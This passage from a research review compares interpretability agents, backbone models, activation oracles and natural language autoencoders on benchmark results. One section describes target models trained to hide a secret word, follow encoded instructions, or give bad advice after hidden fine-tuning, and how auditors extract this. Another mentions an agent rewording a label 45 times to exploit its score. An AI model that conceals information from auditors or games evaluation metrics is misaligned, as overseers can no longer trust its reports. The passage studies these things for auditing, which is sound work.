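| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

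The greater-than circuit is missing, probably because experts put all its attention heads in one group, which leaves no other group to compare them with.

Both systems sorted the heads better than chance, but on average neither did better than the experts on any circuit. The agent had the higher average on the two Mary-and-John circuits and the one-pass system had the higher average on the other three, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Since the agent showed no consistent advantage when the scoring left out the human labels, faulty labels are unlikely to be the whole reason for the tie.

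However, the swap test checks only which heads belong together, not what the system wrote about them, so a coherent group scores the same whether its description is right or wrong. The test may also be unfair to heads in different layers. Two such heads could do the same job but need their input in different forms, and swapping them would then disturb the model for reasons unrelated to their function. The experts scored 0.02 on coloured objects, so either their groups or the distances are poor there.

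Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. Its most practical use may be to let someone studying a new circuit run the agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouettes tended to agree better with the experts' groupings, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On Pythia there was no such relationship.

### InterpAgent's two loops

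Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent works on features, mostly from sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. One of its loops finds features related to a subject, and the other explains them.

To find features for Spanish, for example, the first loop runs prompts in several languages through the target model and records how strongly each feature responds. A program links prompts that produce similar activations and divides them into clusters. It then tests whether each feature is more active on one group of prompts than on the rest, and discards differences that are statistically significant but small. A language model screens the remaining candidates. For the Semitic languages, the statistical tests produced 3,394 candidates, and the language model kept 6.

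The same statistics also work on ordinary neurons, recovering two of four that researchers had identified by hand in a small transformer trained on Python code. The manual analysis had taken about a day, and the program took less than two minutes. However, how well the clustering works seems to depend heavily on the data. Its agreement with the true languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.315 with 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, but about 0.02 with 200 prompts in each of 17.

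The second loop starts with a one-pass label, which the backbone writes from the text that activates the feature most. The agent then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the target model. It scores the label on seven measures:

| Measure | What it captures | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the label is enough to pick out text that activates the feature | Language model |
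| Fuzzing | Whether highlighted tokens are the ones the label would hold responsible | Language model |
| Surprisal | Whether activating text fits the label better than other text does | Language model |
| Embedding similarity | Whether the label is closer in meaning to activating text | Small text-embedding model |
| p-value | Whether the gap in activation could be due to chance | Activations |
| Cohen's d | The size of that gap in standard deviations | Activations |
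| Judge | How well the label sums up the strongest examples | Language model |

The agent revises the label to improve the measures where the label scored worst. Poor detection, for example, suggests that the label is too broad. After up to four revisions, InterpAgent ranks all the labels on each measure and averages the ranks. If labels with quite different meanings do equally well, it reports that the feature responds to more than one thing.

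### What the win rates show

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often the original label or one of its revisions came first:

| Backbone | Features | Original label first | A revision first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that refinement consistently beats one-pass labelling, but their comparison favours refinement because it sets one original label against as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, the original would come first 20 per cent of the time. It came first about that often with Gemini, and for 10 of 60 features with Claude, compared with 12 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini it came first nearly twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that this model's revisions often made the label worse. Runs that stopped early had fewer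 revisions, so the true chance rate may be above 20 per cent. Refinement may therefore have produced a modest gain with Claude and Gemini, but these results are not evidence of a large one.

The order of the winning revisions supports the same conclusion. If each revision improved on the one before, the fourth should win most often. In the larger Gemini run, the four revisions won for 24.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 20 per cent of features respectively, with no upward trend. In the Claude run, the share rose slightly, from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent, but that run covered only 60 features.

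A proper control would have the backbone write five independent one-pass labels and rank them the same way. SAIA was compared with a rival agent in a similar way, using the best of the rival's ten independent runs. The budget for InterpAgent's loop would cover many one-pass labels, since the loop makes 13 model calls per feature instead of one and costs 34 times as much. It still costs only about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini.

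The ranking is also noisy, as one published example shows. The original label for a feature in layer 0 was about knowledge and understanding of technology. The revised labels improved on this by specifying that the activating text was informal French. Two of them described colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but one had a Cohen's d of 2.24, a very large effect in the right direction, and the other had −0.72, in the wrong direction. Because these two labels were almost identical in meaning, most of that gap must come from the test prompts.

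In another example, revising the label made it worse. The original label for a feature in layer 4 mentioned medical research. The revisions drifted to pharmacology and geometry, and later ones added Spanish word forms. None of them ranked above the original, and a plain label from the first loop, "Coding snippets and equations", ranked above them all. InterpAgent reported that the feature had several meanings.

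Some of the noise comes from the measures themselves. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedures for scoring feature labels. The choice of procedure affected the scores more than differences between the autoencoders did. InterpAgent gives detection and fuzzing equal weight, but in that study detection was the most stable measure tried and fuzzing was unreliable in every condition.

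InterpAgent's interventions are better evidence of what experiments can add. After it linked a feature to Spanish and Hispanic culture, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued "Hello, my name is". The continuation changed from one about Michael at the University of Iowa to one about Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica. A list of activating texts could not have shown that the feature influences what the model writes. By default, interventions do not count towards the ranking, so the win rates do not reflect them.

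### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for the tie on circuits is that the first results usually contained the answer. Before it chose any experiment on head 9.9, the agent had noted that the head attends to the person who isn't giving and strongly promotes that person's name. This is nearly all of the published label, and a one-pass system with similar results could write it too. Later experiments could only refine an explanation that would already have scored well.

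How much experiments can improve an explanation also depends on the task. An expert's label for a circuit component describes what it does on one type of sentence, so its behaviour on other text hardly matters. But a label for a feature has to hold for any text, and the examples that activate the feature most strongly show what it responds to, not which similar text it ignores. In an example from *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the one-pass label for a feature in the language model Qwen3-4B was English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't" and got no activation, because the feature responds only to "can't". Ten examples of "can't" would fit either label, so only a counterexample could rule out the broader one.

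How much an agent gains from choosing its own experiments probably depends on the feature. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes an agent whose labels predicted activations 7.7 per cent more accurately than those of existing methods on features that are hard to interpret. Easy features leave less room for improvement. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that counterexamples close in meaning to the activating sentences expose this more effectively. A one-pass system could receive such counterexamples in its fixed set.

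An agent's advantage can depend on the measure, even when the task and the model stay the same. Han and colleagues compared their agent with one-pass labels on 120 features from three language models, using GPT-5 as the backbone for both. In one test, a model wrote new sentences from the label alone, and the score was the share that strongly activated the feature. Averaged over the 12 layers they studied, the agent scored 0.59 and the one-pass system 0.30. In the other test, a model used the label to predict the feature's activations on existing text, and the agent's lead was much smaller, 0.71 to 0.64. The first test favours the agent because it resembles the agent's own procedure of writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature.

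The advantage can disappear on a measure that resembles one-pass labelling. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing hypotheses and steering the target model. They compared it with Delphi, a standard one-pass labeller, on 27 features from Gemma 2. The agent averaged 81.6 per cent across detection, fuzzing and an embedding score, while Delphi averaged 83.8 per cent. Human experts, who could also test prompts and steer the model, averaged 67.6 per cent.

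The experts' labels scored badly partly because they were careful. One label described a feature that responds to "so" or "thus" within "so far" or "thus far", and to "to" within "to date". That label scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5. The scoring model has to apply the label to new text, and qualifications make that harder. The agent adapted to this, and in one run it made 45 attempts to reword its label for a gain of 2 per cent, without investigating further. Steering could have explained the roughly 15 per cent of features that mainly affect the model's next word, but the agent rarely used it because such explanations don't improve the score.

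Parkhamchuk and Payne also tried a simple script that went through several labelling strategies and kept the label with the highest score. It beat both Delphi and the agent. The script is close to the control that InterpAgent lacks, and its result suggests that generating several labels and selecting one can raise a score as much as investigation does. Whether the selected label is also more accurate depends on the measure, and Parkhamchuk and Payne think their approaches were learning to exploit the one they used.

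No published study has yet compared an agent with a one-pass system using the same backbone and budget on unfamiliar targets with known answers. SAIA's tests on artificial classifiers are the closest to this, and in them the agent that checked its conclusions did better. But AuditBench's agent gained more from scaffolded tools than from choosing its own prompts, so some of the benefit of experimenting may come from more varied evidence, which a one-pass system could also receive.

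## How much do the results depend on the strength of the general model?

AuditBench's small investigator improved greatly once a scaffold wrote its prompts, although its backbone model stayed the same. To measure what a stronger backbone adds, researchers have to change only the model and keep the task and tools fixed. Three benchmarks have done this, one in 2023 and two in 2026.

### Functions with known definitions

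Before MAIA, MIT CSAIL built a text-only agent that investigated functions written as short programs instead of real neurons. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) presents more than 2,000 of these functions. A thousand work on numbers, and some are noisy or return wrong values within one interval. Another thousand change strings, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter. The rest imitate parts of a language model. *Entity* functions score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept such as road transport. *Relation* functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, and some return "undefined" for one region.

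The agent cannot see a function's code. It chooses inputs, runs the function on them and reads the outputs, repeating this until it is ready to write a description. For functions on numbers and strings, it also writes code, which the researchers compared with the real function. To score the descriptions, they fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, to pick which of three examples fitted each one, so guessing would score about 0.33. The fine-tuned model matched true descriptions to examples more accurately than GPT-4 did.

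| Backbone | Numbers | Strings | Entities | Entities, with examples | Relations | Relations, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The number and string columns give the success rate of the agent's code, and the other columns give the success rate of its descriptions. The differences between models are large, partly because the Llama models often made up a function's output instead of running the function. They averaged 1.4 rounds of interaction per function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

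GPT-4 still failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It usually found the general behaviour but missed local exceptions. It could also misread the result of a good experiment. For example, one function stays at 9.7, drops steeply between about 4 and 8, and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which was enough to locate the drop, but reported it as lying between −6 and 0.

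In the columns marked "with examples", the agent started with the function's outputs on ten inputs, two of them related to the function. With these examples, GPT-3.5 caught up with GPT-4 on entity functions, but GPT-4 kept a clear lead on relations. Without examples, the agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. People had chosen the related inputs for each function, so the examples revealed part of the answer.

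*FADE* (2025), a study of feature descriptions, found that better models write better labels in one-pass labelling too. Comparisons between labelling methods may depend less on the model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compared three styles of feature description and found that their relative performance was nearly the same whether GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini wrote and graded the descriptions.

### HYVE: where each backbone fails

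Khan and colleagues took HYVE's 84 small transformers from a collection called InterpBench to keep backbones from relying on memorised circuits. A compiler had turned short programs into transformers, and further training had given them more realistic weights while preserving their circuits. Khan and colleagues traced all 163 circuit components back to the programs and wrote down what each one does.

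In one of these networks, the output at each position is the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP in the first layer marks every x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, HYVE investigated the MLP as follows:

1. *Observe.* It recorded the MLP's output for different tokens and found that the output for "x" differed sharply from the rest, which were nearly alike.
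2. *Hypothesise.* It proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is "x".
3. *Validate.* It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c". The network's answer changed almost as much as if the token itself had changed.

HYVE gets up to five attempts to run its code in each stage and may try three hypotheses per component. Once it has covered the whole circuit, it gives each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and describes the network's overall task.

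| Backbone | Correct tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without error | Cost of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $77 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | about 10 GPU-hours |

The tags are a weak test of the backbones, because labelling every MLP a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64 per cent) without any experiments. The written descriptions separate the models better. Claude and Gemini are level on the descriptions, but Gemini is ahead on the overall task.

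The researchers rated individual steps for 17 components to see where runs went wrong. The three proprietary models each averaged 1.94 out of 2 for how well their hypotheses followed from the observations. Qwen averaged 1.41 because it often added details that the evidence did not support. A hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be wrong, so these ratings do not mean that the stronger models have mastered this step.

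Validation plans were weaker. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71 out of 2, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The two raters agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, but language-model judges that scored every plan in the benchmark also put GPT-5.4 well ahead. A typical incomplete plan for the averaging head was to remove its contribution and measure how the answer changed. This can show that the head matters, but not whether it averages all earlier positions, which is what it does, or attends mainly to the x's, as one agent wrongly reported.

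Runs without validation, in which HYVE's initial hypotheses went straight into the final answer, give the clearest evidence that validation limits the agent. In these runs, the three proprietary models named the right task in 60 to 69 per cent of cases, a spread of 9 points, compared with 20 points when validation was included. Gemini gained 14 points from validation and Claude gained 10, while GPT-5.4 gained only 3, probably because so much of its code crashed. More than half of the difference between these three models therefore arose after they had formed their initial hypotheses. Qwen was already far behind at that stage, with 24 per cent correct without validation and 25 per cent with it.

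Many of the crashes came from simple errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape or a result saved under the wrong name. A better scaffold could prevent some of these without a stronger model. The scaffold also affects how much evidence an agent collects. On 31 of the tasks, the researchers compared HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same Claude model in both. The two identified the task equally often, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the sample inputs and outputs. A high task score can therefore reflect good guessing, so the descriptions of components deserve more weight.

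The ranking of the backbones changed again on a real model. Khan and colleagues gave HYVE ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output pointed towards the right number, even when removing it made little difference. Claude avoided this mistake with a head that carries the third number. It first hypothesized that the model depends on this head, but ablating the head did not lower accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with two others that do the same job, and accuracy fell. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that the benchmark's ranking may not carry over to natural circuits.

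### Searching 131,072 features

HYVE's backbones are given the components they have to explain. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find the right part of a model themselves. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing, and searches the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the one that best represents it. The target model is Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time, and a tool returns either the most active features or the activations of particular candidates. Ten agents each attempted 20 of these searches, with three attempts per search.

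The overall score is the average of three measures. *Activation* runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the chosen feature separates texts that express the concept from similar texts that do not, such as English sentences about Portuguese. For *steering*, the researchers steer Gemma with the feature and GPT-4o judges how much more the output expresses the concept. *Rank* compares the feature's prominence with that of a reference feature chosen by experts:

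Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Here r_f is the average position of the agent's feature when all 131,072 features are ranked by activation on texts that express the concept, and r_exp is the same average for the experts' feature. A score of 100 means the two averages are equal.

| Backbone | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
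| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

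The top three agents are within a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs of Kimi K3 or Sonnet 5. Further down, the order depends heavily on the Rank measure. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered Gemma slightly better than the experts' feature did. Its average position was 643, compared with 13 for the experts' feature, so it scored only 4 for Rank even though it was in the top 0.5% of the dictionary. Without Rank, Sol would move from seventh to fifth, and the best five agents would be within 1.5 points of each other.

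Tan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between agents' overall scores and an index of general ability. The correlation is based on four models, and a random ordering of four would match the index at least that well one time in six. Chance also plays a large part in individual searches. Agents chose the same feature in all three runs on only 20 to 55 per cent of the tasks. Counting only Grok 4.6's best steering result from three runs on each task would have raised its average from 31.5 to 46.0, an increase larger than the gap between the best and worst agents.

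More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K3 tested 32 candidate features per task on average, Opus 5 tested 80 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 67. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ended up with the experts' feature almost equally often, in 25 and 24 of their 60 runs. Opus 5 usually tested that feature, but rejected it in 27 runs. In 21 runs, Sonnet 5 saw the feature in the search results but did not test it.

The worst errors came from misreading results, as they had with GPT-4 in FIND. Opus 5 did well on the cat task. It found that a promising feature also fired on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected the feature because it detected letters instead of animals. But in one Portuguese search, it submitted a feature that had responded more to the English control sentence than to the Portuguese original. GLM-5.2, searching for a feature for clinical symptoms, chose one that fired strongly on a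 medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed that response as negligible in its report.

The gap between agents and experts is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because the researchers had checked the experts' features against the same texts they later used for scoring, which the agents never saw. The benchmark's simpler comparisons, with unsteered output and with a random direction, test whether the chosen feature affects Gemma but not whether finding it takes a capable agent. The obvious baseline for testing this is a program that runs a fixed set of matching and contrasting texts and picks the feature with the largest difference in activation. The experts' procedure was fairly similar, since for most concepts it drew candidates from twelve texts and checked them on twenty more. Such a program might therefore do well, although someone would still have to write the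 texts.

No one appears to have published a later comparison of backbone models on these tasks, so the effect of using Claude Fable 5.2 or another late-2026 model is unknown.

### Strength and breadth

*Strength* means how well a model reasons, writes code and keeps track of evidence. *Breadth* means the range of subjects it knows. The experiments mostly vary strength. Llama-2 and Sonnet 5, for example, differ greatly in ability, but both learned from text on almost every subject. If a weaker general model does as well as a stronger one, this is evidence only against the claim that the agent needs a frontier general model.

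The results suggest that a stronger model helps a lot at first and then makes less difference. The weakest models in FIND could barely experiment, and Qwen was far behind in HYVE. The leading models in SAEScientist-Bench perform similarly, and better code around the model would fix some of HYVE's failures. An agent probably needs a good model, but not the best one available. It is uncertain how weak the model can be before results get much worse. OpenMAIA, for example, runs on a model with eight billion parameters, but nobody has scored its labels.

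Stronger models usually know more as well, so much better results from them would not prove that broad knowledge matters. FIND's numeric functions help separate strength from breadth of knowledge, because describing a sine wave takes no knowledge of geography or medicine. The success rate on these functions still rose from 0 with Llama-2 13B to 0.33 with GPT-4, so strength matters even where broad knowledge is of little use.

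Testing the effect of breadth of knowledge would require two backbones that reason and write code equally well, one of which lacks knowledge of certain subjects. Developers could try to produce such a pair by training two models in the same way but filtering, say, biology and medicine out of one model's data. The models would first have to score equally on reasoning and coding tests that do not involve those subjects. Each would then investigate targets inside and outside the missing subjects, such as features for drug doses and for job advertisements. FIND's 140 entity concepts would suit this design.

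If an agent needs broad knowledge, the restricted model should do worse than the other model on the drug-dose feature but equally well on the job-advertisement feature. If the two models did equally well on both, that would be evidence against the need for broad knowledge, at least for tasks of this kind. A further run could let the restricted model search a reference work. If that restored its performance, the agent would need access to the knowledge, but the backbone would not need to contain it.

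None of the three benchmark studies ran this test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The closest case is Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised for programming that did poorly in HYVE. Its results are better explained by a lack of strength than by a lack of breadth, so they are weak evidence that specialists make bad investigators. It is much smaller than frontier models but still has wide general knowledge, and the tasks it failed were mostly things like counting, sorting and matching tokens, which depend little on knowledge of the world.

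## Can a trained explainer replace the general model in reading activations?

Comparing backbones shows how capable the general model has to be, but not whether it has to do every task. Describing what an activation represents is a natural task for a specialized model, because the input is always a set of numbers and the output is always a short text. A *trained explainer* is a model fine-tuned for only this task. Feature describers label one direction in the target model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders describe an activation without needing a question.

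### Labelling a feature from its direction

Early describers, such as the GPT-4 labeller from 2023, worked from text that activates a neuron. In October 2024, Transluce published a describer fine-tuned from a model with only eight billion parameters. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the explainer receives only the feature's direction, as a list of numbers, and writes the label without any activating text.

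The target is Llama-3.1-8B, and the features come from sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 entries for each layer. A language model normally starts by turning each token into a vector. The researchers replaced one of the explainer's token vectors with the feature's direction, asked what kind of input activates the feature, and trained the explainer to answer with the label from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the target's, an extra matrix converts between them.

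The test used 1,550 features left out of the training. A language model judged how closely each new label matched the catalogue's. A *simulator* then used the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real values. The researchers also tried whole activations, which differ from the features that the explainers had learned from. All scores are out of 100:

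| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Match with catalogue | Simulator score, features | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random matrix at start | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained matrix | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Lookup of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

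Llama-3.1-8B explained itself as well as or better than a model almost nine times its size. Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access*. They favour the explanation that an explainer does well when its own activations resemble the target's, and the table supports this over the self-knowledge that the term suggests. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did equally well. The 70-billion-parameter model nearly caught up on features once the researchers had trained its matrix to align its activations with the target's. It stayed far behind on whole activations, perhaps because one matrix per layer is too crude to translate between the models.

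Similarity also reduces the number of examples an explainer needs. With 1,024 features per layer (0.8 per cent of the total), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final match with the catalogue, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent of its final match. The trained explainer's labels predicted activations slightly better than the catalogue's labels, scoring 45.1 against 43.3, which the researchers attributed to errors in the catalogue.

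The same kind of training can teach a model to predict the results of experiments. After training on the outcomes of activation patching, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact effect of a patch on its own output 64 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without the training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict Qwen's outcomes, was right 54 per cent of the time. An agent that could run the patches itself might use such predictions to decide which to try first, but it would not rely on them for the results.

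### Asking questions about an activation

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to in general, but an auditor often needs to know what the target model represents at one point in one conversation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations from the target and answer plain-English questions about them, such as whether the text that produced the activations is a favourable review.

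The question contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the target's activation vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at the placeholder:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If hᵢ has length 20 and vᵢ has length 300, the formula shrinks vᵢ to length 20 before adding it. This puts activations from any layer on a similar scale. The oracle's later layers process the altered placeholder along with the question, and the oracle generates its answer.

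The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the target model had been given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about how the assistant was behaving. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, and examples of this task can be made from any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an oracle with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

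More varied training made the oracles better. Training on all three tasks gave the best result in ten of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Adding tasks also adds examples, so the researchers ran a comparison with the total fixed at 400,000 training examples. The oracle that had also learned to predict surrounding text still did better on most measures, although it had seen fewer questions and answers.

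### Secrets and hidden training

The hardest tests used models that conceal information. Twenty of them play a guessing game in which they hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. When asked one direct question, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. Another target model follows encoded instructions, and on this test the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier method 52 per cent. The oracle also outperformed the earlier method on a third set of models, which conceal their assumption about the user's gender. Methods that only prompt the target did at least as well as the oracle on one of the three tests, mostly by starting the user's message with words like "The secret is" and letting the target finish it.

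The competing methods were pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task. The oracle needed far less preparation, although the researchers wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that performed better on a separate set of prompts.

In another test, the researchers trained six models to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They ran each model and its original version on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. An auditing agent read the oracle's description and wrote a hypothesis about the training. The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, the same as with an existing method that needs about 100 trial runs to tune. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the subject of the advice but had not recognized that something was wrong with the model.

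To test whether an oracle does more than recover the text behind the activations and guess from it, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a name. The person's favourite food, for example, is not in the prompt, so an oracle can get it only from what the target model has learned. The open-weight models' oracles answered such questions correctly about 14 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent without training, and Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle reached 35 per cent. Oracles can therefore recover information that is not in the prompt, but not reliably. Some of the failures may come from the targets, which answered open questions about these people correctly over 80 per cent of the time but did little better than chance when asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

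The training does not teach an oracle to express doubt, so it answers even when the activation contains no answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training questions about instructions. Many of these are hard to answer from activations, so the oracle learns to guess. Replacing them with better questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies the opposite error, in which an oracle fails to report a particular concept that is present in the activation. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that the target model does not represent a concept just because the oracle does not mention it.

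An auditor would like to know which of an oracle's answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The best was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one, which also made its answers more accurate. This suits a task with a known vocabulary, but an auditor looking for unknown behaviour has no such list, and somebody, probably a general model, would have to write it. This is one reason why good results on guessing tasks may not carry over to open-ended audits, where Sheshadri and colleagues found that an oracle's usefulness varied greatly between targets.

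The question can also mislead the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the score by about 10 points. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a made-up account of how memorable a brand name was. An explainer that receives no question can't be misled in this way.

### From an activation to text and back

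Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents an explainer of this sort to a general audience, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the technical account. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The *verbaliser* receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Nobody knows for certain what a given activation represents, so there are no known correct explanations to train on, but the pair can be scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

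Both models start as copies of the target. The verbaliser takes the activation in place of a token's vector, much as Li and colleagues' describer does. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. If h is an activation, z the verbaliser's text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here E means the average over many activations and the texts written for them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with that of a lazy reconstructor that always returns the average activation h̄:

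FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it returns (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The average error L is 0.13, so the FVE is 1 − 0.13 / 0.5 = 0.74. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always returns the average would score 0.

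Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be considering at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the guesses. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open-weight models, the verbaliser writes a group of texts for each activation. Each text's reward is its negative reconstruction error, and training makes texts like the higher-reward ones more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

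The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. When the researchers skipped the first stage, in which the verbaliser learns to imitate Claude's guesses, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The explanations are in plain English largely because of that stage.

The text can still have a measurable connection to what the target does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered Opus with the difference between the two resulting vectors. When the steering was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some endings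 were odd.

NLAs have also helped researchers investigate a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before an obvious cue such as vodka appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

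### The auditing game without the training data

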